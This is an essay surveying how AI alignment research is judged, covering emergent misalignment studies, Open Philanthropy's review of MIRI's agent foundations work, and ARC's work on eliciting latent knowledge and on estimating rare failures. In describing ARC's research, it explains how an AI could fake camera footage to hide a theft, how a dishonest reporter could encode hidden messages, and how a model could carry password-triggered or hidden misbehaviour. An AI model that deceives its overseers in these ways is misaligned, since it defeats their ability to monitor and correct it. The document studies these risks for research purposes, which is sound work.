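Later training on as many as 10,000 harmless examples did not reliably remove the hidden misalignment. Inoculation also left some, which could be triggered by instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt, even if they meant the opposite. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data from the founding experiment also became misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose. Betley and Evans worked on both studies, so they were correcting their own earlier result.

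Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a simpler flaw in their first experiment, where the safe training answers were much longer than the risky ones. A model trained on risky financial advice had seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then stay aligned through another round of bad advice. When the researchers matched the answer lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

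### Easy to study, or important

The 2025 Shallow Review counts 17 outputs on emergent misalignment in the agenda's first year and six on debate, a method that dates from 2018. Much of that difference probably arises because emergent misalignment experiments take less time and effort. For *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) ran a variation alone in an afternoon, with Claude writing almost all of the code. He trained a model on unpleasant but harmless answers about excrement, and it became misaligned too.

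Cheap experiments helped researchers find mistakes quickly, including some in the founding study, but they also let people produce papers without improving the measurement. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored identical answers with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. When they repeated Bostock's experiment and the one on unpopular tastes with a small Llama model, 4.5 and 5.9 per cent of coherent answers counted as misaligned. Those rates are close to the 6 per cent in Betley's registered test. The models and questions differed, so the rates can't be compared exactly, but a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that a model has learned anything like malice. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*,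 discounted answers that had drifted into fiction or merely gave poor advice, and found only traces of the effect in two of their data sets.

The critic peter johnson 1 doubts that emergent misalignment is a special phenomenon. He argues that models generalise every concept they learn, so "emergent misalignment" no more deserves a name than "emergent sportiness" would. He may be right about the mechanism, but the surveyed experts presumably knew that models generalise and still failed to predict this case. Developers also have more reason to care about a model generalising malice than sportiness.

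A better measure could make the many small studies easier to compare. Domingues and colleagues tested eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on eight models and 13 training sets. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that a rise from 60 to 80 per cent gives 0.5, because it uses half the room left for things to get worse. A rise from 0 to 20 per cent gives only 0.2. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46 to 70 per cent, so its large values partly reflect this choice of scale.

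The old eight-question rate correlated well with the average change (0.84). But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Researchers who varied the data and the model but kept Betley's measure could therefore have missed differences in what their models had learned.

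## Agent foundations: the expert review of 2016 and its sequel

Work in agent foundations consists mostly of definitions and theorems about ideal reasoners. It can't be checked by rescoring a fine-tuned model's answers, as a claim about emergent misalignment can, so a funder who wants to know whether the work is any good has to ask people who understand it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried this in 2016 with the agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

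MIRI's researchers believed that developers who lack a principled account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing an advanced one, some of which could be catastrophic. MIRI's executive director, Soares (2016), wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that they tried to design a safe system in theory, assuming a computer the size of Jupiter if necessary, and worked on whatever they still could not do. He said they did not usually start from an imagined disaster.

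### Odds on unproved statements

They could not assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Suppose a woman knows exactly which program a computer is running but has not seen its output. She may be unsure of the output because the program's input came from a coin toss she missed, or because the program calculates the 87,653rd digit of π and she has not done the calculation. She could resolve the first kind of uncertainty by looking at the coin, but the second only by further reasoning. MIRI called the second kind logical uncertainty.

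*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. One of the theory's rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, then in the logician's sense every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a person who follows the rule must be as sure of B as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and she must give B a probability of zero. She therefore can't follow the rules unless she already knows whether the digit is a 7, although a sensible person who didn't know would give B a probability of about 10 per cent.

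Statisticians and philosophers had known about this problem since at least 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues write that a major obstacle was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution, so people listed properties that a good reasoner should have. The paper collects 17 of them. For example, a reasoner's probabilities should match how often similar statements turn out to be true, and the reasoner should not be certain of anything without a proof. No method can have all 17, because three of them cannot all hold at once.

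### A market in theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives it a probability of 50 per cent must buy or sell shares at 50 cents. Traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices, and each must be able to work out its trades reasonably quickly. A reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount of money.

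Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n grows. A trader can sell one share for each new digit, receiving 30 cents each time and paying out $1 about one time in ten. The trader then earns an average of 20 cents a share and can go on doing so forever. A logical inductor's prices can't allow this endless profit, so if no quick program can predict late digits of π, the price must eventually settle near 10 cents. Or suppose the reasoner prices two statements that cannot both be true at 60 cents each. A trader can sell both for $1.20 and will pay out at most $1. Because neither trader has to calculate a digit or prove a statement, a logical inductor can reach good probabilities long before it finds the proofs.

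The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion by simulating a growing number of traders, combining them into one, and setting prices at which the combined trader would not trade. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm around only two of the 17 properties, that a computer can run it and that traders cannot exploit it, and then proved that ten others follow. This is the best argument for the result, because people had proposed many of those ten separately over several decades.

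The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it can't select which questions are worth computing. Most of its guarantees concern the long run, so it could assign a probability of 30% to each claim about the first billion digits and still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They are unsure whether it satisfies another property on the list, that known facts should be able to support a new theory. Their example is Mercury's orbit and general relativity, the case that led Lakatos to amend his test.

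### The design of the review

Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI worked outside academia on problems that did not belong to any one subfield, so few people could judge its work. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. It asked that the selection favour newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute, and avoid work on which one of Open Philanthropy's advisors, Paul Christiano, had collaborated.

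One of the five, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, was about a proof-checking program that can reason about itself. The other four were about logical uncertainty: an unfinished draft called *Optimal Predictors*, the papers *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, and logical induction, which was still unpublished.

Each of the four written papers had two reviewers from among Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and one or two from a group of eight external reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it bore on safety. The staff and advisors then met for a day to discuss everything.

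The review was carefully designed for a grant of this size, but it was weakest on logical induction, the result that mattered most. No external reviewer assessed that result, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano saw it presented and reviewed it.

### Relevance and progress

The reviewers considered the agenda's importance separately from the team's progress, since a team can make rapid progress on a problem that does not matter. To judge importance, they considered whether solving the agenda's problems would reduce the risk from advanced AI. The advisors generally did not think it would be crucial. Some thought it could help but that progress would be difficult. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural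 networks. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, but called this conclusion particularly tentative.

The other question was how much progress MIRI had made. Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the paper on proof-checking, which its external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Summarising the advisors' discussion, Open Philanthropy compared all the work they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

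The comparison is slightly unfair because it covers only five pieces of work, chosen partly to show what newer staff could do. Open Philanthropy left out a game theory paper that MIRI had also submitted, which appeared at a leading AI conference and which Soares had expected to impress reviewers more than two of the papers they read. A commenter on MIRI's fundraising appeal that autumn thought the comparison harsh for a similar reason, although he found the review as a whole worrying. Still, MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015, and a funder could reasonably expect more than one student's work for that.

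### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 for one year. It made the grant mainly because it doubted its own verdict. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, so it might understand something the reviewers had missed, and it was unlikely to get support from ordinary funders. Open Philanthropy also wanted more technical people working on AI risk, with more varied approaches, and noted that MIRI had recently added a second agenda closer to machine learning.

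In Laudan's terms, Open Philanthropy paid MIRI to pursue an idea that Open Philanthropy itself did not accept. But the size of the grant is a poor guide to what anyone thought of the theorems, because part of the money had nothing to do with the promise of the research. Advisors and staff agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. Open Philanthropy also thought it owed MIRI something for the considerable staff time the review had taken.

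### What MIRI predicted

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI what it expected them to contain. Soares replied with probabilities, which he said he had not thought about very hard.

| Work | Soares's forecast for external reviews (bad / middling / good) | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive, practical use uncertain |
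| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Not very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Adds little; gaps in the main proof |

He was broadly right about the lukewarm reception but wrong about the proof-checking paper. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer reported several problems in the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* but suspected that MIRI could repair them. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

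MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI's research had made substantial progress. If that is true, the reviews are weak evidence. For example, if good work has a 60 per cent chance of a lukewarm review and mediocre work has an 80 per cent chance, a funder who starts at even odds should lower the probability that the work is good only from 50 to 43 per cent after one such review. But MIRI can't treat its correct forecast as support for its work, because someone who thought the work mediocre would have made the same forecast.

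Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had explained in advance why he expected experts to miss the progress. He thought progress at this stage meant clearer concepts, and gave the off switch as an example. People first joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Later someone realises that nobody knows how to specify a system that does not care whether it is switched off. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for such a system failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as progress because the next researcher would know the problem was there. He expected the eventual solutions to have cores so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

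The external reviewers, by contrast, judged novelty, difficulty and the quality of the argument. Yudkowsky may be right that difficulty is a bad measure, but he does not explain how an outsider could distinguish a valuable idea that looks simple from a trivial one.

*Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* show how reviewing papers separately can go wrong. The first gave a method for respecting logical relations between statements, and the second gave a method for learning how often similar statements are true. Soares agreed with reviewers that neither was compelling alone, but he found it interesting that the obvious methods for the two tasks did not fit together. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) argued that the two papers had therefore been important steps, and that reviewers may not have been able to tell this from the papers alone.

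### Where the disagreement lay

Much of the disagreement was about safety rather than the mathematics. One advisor argued that long-run guarantees were the wrong concern, because people need to know whether a particular system is behaving reasonably now. The advisor preferred work like a recent correction to Q-learning, a popular method for teaching a system by trial and error. Q-learning made systems overestimate how good their situation was, and researchers had found a version that reduced this error and performed better.

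Soares agreed that this was good research. But he expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to do it anyway, so MIRI would add less there than on problems those researchers would ignore. He thought he and the advisors agreed that developers would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. But MIRI thought aligning such systems without that understanding would be much harder than the advisors did. Soares also suspected that he was more hopeful than the advisors that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

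If this diagnosis is right, the advisors would have needed a reason to think that less principled methods would fail before they accepted that the agenda was relevant, and better theorems would not have persuaded them.

### Dewey's credences

In 2017, Dewey published his own assessment of the part of the agenda that MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which included logical uncertainty and decision theory. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20 per cent chance that this work would significantly help people build aligned systems, assuming it matured and they did little other alignment research.

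AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. One of Dewey's reasons was that he knew of no case in which anyone had used AIXI or a similarly complete description to fix a real AI system or prevent a fault in one. He also thought that more AI researchers would have taken up the work if it were very promising.

He halved his estimate to about 10 per cent after considering the alternatives, chiefly Christiano's idea of training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. If that worked, MIRI's theory would add little. The halving implies that in about half the cases where the theory would have helped, other research would be enough without it.

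Dewey did not consider 10 per cent a reason to stop. Few others would fund or do the work, so a grant could make a real difference if the work turned out to matter. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether it did, and was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth.

Dewey also reported a case that counts against one of his own arguments. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had seriously examined it thought so. Yet it had few advocates among professional philosophers, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. The same factors could also have explained MIRI's reputation among AI researchers, but Dewey thought they did not, because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied the work closely and been impressed.

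Soares replied that Dewey had described MIRI's case fairly but that he would change one step. He thought a flawed design would probably produce a system that did not work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but could not correct in time, rather than lead straight to catastrophe. He compared early design mistakes to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. As precedents, he cited Bayes, Shannon, Turing and Pearl, whose basic theories engineers do use. Dewey was asking for complete descriptions of an ideal agent, and Soares for theories of one aspect of reasoning, so they could agree about the history and still draw different conclusions from it.

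Another reader objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, and that many of their problems would arise for MIRI too.

### One favourable review

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It was less worried by then that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had made several others in the field. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded this researcher as outstanding, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors agreed. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was comparably excited about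 MIRI's research.

Open Philanthropy made this increase after one good review, though it stated that it would not normally make a comparable grant on that ground alone. Most of its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One enthusiastic reviewer can matter a great deal for that narrower claim. If the value of an agenda lies mostly in a small chance of a very large success, a funder learns more from finding one excellent researcher who sees its value than from finding five more who are mildly uninterested.

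How much weight one enthusiastic review deserves depends on how many researchers the funder asked. Suppose each excellent researcher independently has a 10 per cent chance of liking a mediocre result. If the funder asks one, enthusiasm is informative. If it asks ten, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will like the result. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant does not give the number of researchers it asked.

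The commenter who found the 2016 review worrying had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. He conceded that he had lost.

### Finding someone to judge

The four technical advisors best able to judge MIRI's relevance to safety were working on a different research agenda. They had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which frames its problems in terms of machine learning. A reader of Dewey's assessment pointed out in 2017 that all four had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have asked anyone from MIRI's side of the field to criticise its grant to OpenAI, where two of the four then worked.

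This complaint about the process is fair, but it doesn't explain the verdict very well. Christiano had the most developed rival programme, yet according to Open Philanthropy he tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. He had begun with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and later returned to theory with an organisation of his own. The external professors had no competing plan for aligning AI, and most of them were unimpressed too. Their own weakness was that they did not know why anyone cared about these problems. One described MIRI's researchers as smart people without "real computer science sensibilities", then mentioned not having read the papers carefully.

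A defender of the choice of advisors said he could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano. The reader replied with eight other names, but three of those people had joined MIRI since the grant. Learning enough to judge an agenda takes so long that, in a field this small, most people who do it end up working on that agenda or a competing one.

Open Philanthropy's division of labour was a sensible response. A professor of computer science can judge whether a proof is correct and new without having a view on AI risk, and only the question of relevance needs someone with a stake. Asking MIRI for forecasts was also useful, because it committed MIRI to an account of what the reviews would show before anyone had seen them. Open Philanthropy could have gone further by asking MIRI's researchers to review the advisors' own agendas. This would have shown whether each side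 was equally hard on the other, though it would not have produced a neutral judge.

### What became of the programme

By MIRI's account, agent foundations was its focus from 2013 until 2017, when it moved most of its effort to new, more engineering-heavy directions. It kept most of the new research private. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, but he said they were moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

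The project's failure does not prove that the 2016 reviewers were right, because the project began after their review. MIRI's public theoretical work continued alongside the project. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a framework in which the line between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to describe the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider. A revised paper by Kosoy and Appel, apparently based on the draft that had divided the reviewers, appeared in a logic journal.

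Soares set the theory's one dated target, which he called a very ambitious benchmark. The aim was to develop by 2020 a version of AIXI that is part of the world it reasons about (AIXI itself stands outside its world). MIRI's account of 2020 does not report such a version. Missing so ambitious a target is only mild evidence against an agenda, though few safety agendas have set a target specific enough to check.

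Funding did not closely track research results. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, almost nine times its first grant to the institute. That same year, MIRI announced that its main project had failed.

In January 2024 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would therefore press governments for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. That summer the researcher abramdemski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of the change.

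MIRI's pessimism in 2024 does not settle whether the 2016 verdict on relevance was right either. Open Philanthropy had judged agent foundations less promising than other research, whereas MIRI despaired of the whole field, including the research Open Philanthropy preferred. The two positions overlap on deep learning. Open Philanthropy's advisors had been most confident that agent foundations would not help if advanced AI came soon and through deep learning, and the systems that now worry MIRI are products of deep learning. But MIRI concluded that no other research would be ready in time either, which the advisors had not said.

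Some people at MIRI still think the theoretical work was worth doing. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The agenda's small share of recent conference papers is not enough to refute this claim about influence on other researchers, since ideas can spread without the label. The advisors had rejected a different claim, that solving these problems would be crucial for safety.

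The verdict on progress was at least partly out of date within about a year, after logical induction was made public and a respected outsider praised it. The verdict on relevance has lasted longer, but nobody has tested it directly. Dewey said in 2017 that his estimate would be most likely to rise if someone used a theory of this kind to explain, predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He thought even the attempt would be very informative.

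## The Alignment Research Center: progress by counterexample and proof

Paul Christiano, one of the advisors who assessed MIRI's theorems in 2016, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit with its own theoretical programme. Open Philanthropy had needed outside experts to judge MIRI's theory, but ARC's researchers tried to judge their own proposals as they worked. They rejected any proposal as soon as one of them could describe a conceivable case in which it would fail.

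### A diamond and a camera

The first major problem ARC worked on was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report facts that its calculations depend on but its output does not show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond.

The diamond is in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its owner can watch through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so the AI system does. The core of the system is a predictor. Given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would get a high rating.

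Some actions produce good footage of a bad outcome. The system might let a thief leave with the diamond while the camera shows a faked picture of it. To forecast that footage, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and in this sense it "knows" the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter is honest, the owner can reject the action without understanding how the tampering works.

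More cameras might help, but a capable enough system could fool those too. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works whatever the model learns and needs only slightly more computing power than training without it.

### One round of the game

They look for such a method by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a conceivable world where it might fail. The builder says how the reporter should behave in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

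The builder's first strategy is to train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see exactly what happened. The hope is that the reporter stays honest in hard cases. In the breaker's world, the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams that use arrows and probabilities to show how variables depend on each other. The predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the people's net has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack".

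The builder wants a direct translator, a reporter that finds the diamond among the predictor's points and describes its position in the person's terms. The breaker proposes a human simulator, a reporter that uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two reporters would answer the question of whether the diamond is still on the pedestal as follows.

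| What happens | In the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it while the camera shows a faked picture | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters do perfectly in training, so nothing in the data favours the honest one. If people label a few examples wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes. The breaker wins the round. Her story only has to be possible, and the reporter's answer has to be plainly wrong about something the predictor got right. She does not have to show that real predictors use Bayes nets or that training would probably produce the human simulator.

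The builder next proposes having a person run the vault and try to fool the people watching, so that she can supply correct labels for harder cases. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and she exploits one of them. An observer who checks only three others notices nothing, so a reporter that imitates him gives wrong answers in training. But a reporter that instead imitated an ideal observer who checks all hundred would pass training and still miss an attack based on transistor physics that nobody knows.

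The builder suggests that AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, for instance through debate or amplification. The breaker replies that training a network may discover some facts with far less computation than any process that also explains them, so the assistants could exceed the limit on computing. The builder then suggests that people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best, and the breaker answers that the best one may have no variable for "diamond".

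Christiano and colleagues call this last difficulty ontology identification, and much of their work came to focus on it. The game had turned a vague wish for honesty into a narrower question about how to recognise familiar objects in an unfamiliar description of the world, though it had not solved anything. Yudkowsky had claimed the same sort of progress for MIRI's failed off-switch proposal. ARC's version is easier for an outsider to check because every step is written out.

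Lakatos described mathematics similarly in *Proofs and Refutations*, where a class keeps revising a theorem about polyhedra as pupils find solids that contradict it. But the pupils had to produce an actual solid, while ARC's breaker needs only a coherent story, and people can disagree about which stories are coherent.

### Paying for new strategies

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for strategies that could survive the game. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required each new entry to deal with every counterexample ARC had already posted. In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Its *ELK prize results* lists a final total of 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

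ARC paid for proposals that overcame the counterexamples listed so far, then published new counterexamples to them, so a prize did not mean that a proposal worked. The largest group, sixteen winning entries, proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal activations. An honest reporter's answers should be useful because they describe what is really happening. The breaker replies that a dishonest reporter could use its answers as a code. When asked about things a person cannot check, such as events on the dark side of the moon, it can choose whichever answers give the other system the most information.

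Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers be required to change gradually. For example, suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. Honest answers about the ninth and tenth attempts are nearly the same, but the human simulator switches from "No" to "Yes". The breaker answers that a predictor might store its description of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" would then change little inside the predictor but greatly change the meaning, so honest answers can jump too.

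ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and a few contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. Most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it said they converged more than it had expected. This convergence may mean that the problem has few natural approaches, but it is weak evidence that ARC's list was nearly complete, because the entrants had all been reading the same long report. ARC also set the problem, supplied the counterexamples and judged the results, and it admitted to fuzzy judgement calls and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

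In its 2021 report, ARC aimed to get much closer by the end of 2022 either to solving the problem or to understanding what made it difficult. It could reasonably claim the second of these. The target was rather easy to meet, since a good enough collection of failures would satisfy it.

### Arguments that stop short of proof

ARC then tried to avoid having to find where a predictor represents the diamond. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and looks for a way to distinguish cases where the diamond stays from cases where it only appears to. The idea is to find the reason the predictor normally predicts footage of a diamond, which is that a diamond is there. If a new plan would produce the same footage for a different reason, the owner should be suspicious, even if she cannot say what went wrong.

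To do this, researchers need a precise account of what an explanation is. A complete proof about a large network is probably infeasible, so ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which are formal but can be overturned by later arguments. Their basic step is the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. On its website, ARC called formalising this step "currently central to our approach" to ELK.

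Twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, show how such an argument works. Near a billion, about one number in 21 is prime, so if two numbers that differ by two were prime independently of each other, both would be prime in about one pair in 440. But primes that large are odd, and a number two away from an odd number is also odd, which doubles the estimate to one in 220. Divisibility by three lowers it to about one in 290, and the other small primes bring it to about one in 330, close to what people find by counting. Each step corrects the previous estimate. None of the steps is a proof, and nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

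ARC's underlying assumption, the no-coincidence principle, is that when a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that someone could add as a further argument. Mathematicians' experience gives this some support. But the principle is hard to refute, because a researcher who has not found the structure can always keep looking. Feyerabend made this complaint about research programmes without a time limit.

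Low probability estimation made the idea testable. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, testers who choose inputs at random should expect to need about a billion runs to see it once. Understanding the model could make most of those runs unnecessary. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post by Eric Neyman, gives the example of a disaster that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

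Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who had won an ELK prize, tried the task in 2024 on language models with one, two or four layers. They asked how often a model would output a particular next token (a word or part of one) on inputs from a fixed distribution. They picked tokens with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates with about four billion runs, then allowed each method about 65,000.

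Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects its estimate for having searched. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and uses it to estimate the rare token's chance. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was a mildly negative result for ARC, whose ideas had inspired activation extrapolation. There is still a reason to pursue activation extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, and a model might misbehave only when it receives a secret password that no search would find.

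### Competing with sampling

Neyman admits that until 2025 ARC had no particular benchmark for judging whether its estimates were good enough. ARC then adopted the matching sampling principle (MSP), a conjecture that makes plain sampling the benchmark.

Someone who runs a model on N random inputs and averages the outputs can expect a squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. If a model outputs 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25, so after 10,000 runs the typical error is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. According to the MSP, every architecture has an estimator that does at least this well in about the same time, without relying on samples, provided it receives a suitable explanation of the network. In simplified notation, it requires that

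average over c of [G(θ, π, c) − true average]² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the variance

where G is the estimator, θ the network's weights, π an explanation not much longer than the weights, and c a randomly chosen question about the network. ARC added c because its first version had a counterexample. With only one question to answer, the explanation could simply state the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a program has about a million possible inputs (2²⁰), and a first heuristic argument gives an average output of zero. The program then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1, but a mechanistic estimator counts only the cases it has checked and gives about 0.0001. This seems perverse if the program always outputs 1, but ARC believes that a short explanation would then exist, and that the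 estimate should stay low until that explanation is found. The strictness is meant to guard against deception, since a model that behaves well only on the inputs people check would fool anyone who assumes that the others are similar.

The MSP gave ARC well-defined problems to work on, most of them about multilayer perceptrons, simple networks where each layer feeds into the next.

| Problem | Progress |
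|---|---|
| What share of directions lies on the chosen side of every one of many random planes? | Solved in theory and in practice |
| How often does a random input satisfy a random set of logical conditions? | Solved by a generalisation of the same method |
| What is the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a random matrix of 1s and −1s? | Solved by the same generalisation |
| What is the average output of a very wide multilayer perceptron with random weights? | Algorithm that beats sampling in tests; only a proof sketch in 2025 |
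| The same, for a two-layer network with a trained second layer | Substantial progress, no full solution in 2025 |
| The same, for a random recurrent network, which reuses its weights at every step | Open in 2025 |

For the random perceptrons, ARC uses cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and estimates those of each layer from the layer before. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer calls the result one of the "crown jewels" of the approach. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random perceptrons. The contest is a better test than the ELK prize because entrants can show they have won without persuading ARC that a story is plausible.

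### From random networks to real ones

A random network has learned nothing, so a critic can fairly question whether these results are relevant to the models companies deploy. ARC's own work partly supports this criticism. The cumulant method leaves out the more complicated statistics, which works because they matter little when the weights are random. Neyman does not expect the method to work on the two-layer problem, where training may make those statistics the important ones.

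He replies that structure should help a mechanistic estimator. If the estimator can match sampling on every network, it should do much better than sampling on highly structured ones, such as trained networks. He presents this as a hope, and it depends on first matching sampling on every network. Plain sampling is also a weak baseline, and importance sampling beat it in Wu and Hilton's experiment. ARC's researchers answer that a cleverer sampler must exploit some structure in the network, and that a mechanistic estimator could exploit it too.

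Winer acknowledges that much is still missing. In the plan he describes, ARC would watch a model's training, record structure as it forms, and turn the record into an explanation for the estimator. ARC would record the structure during training because a finished network could be too scrambled for anyone to recover it. Developers would then estimate the model's chance of causing a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was acceptably low.

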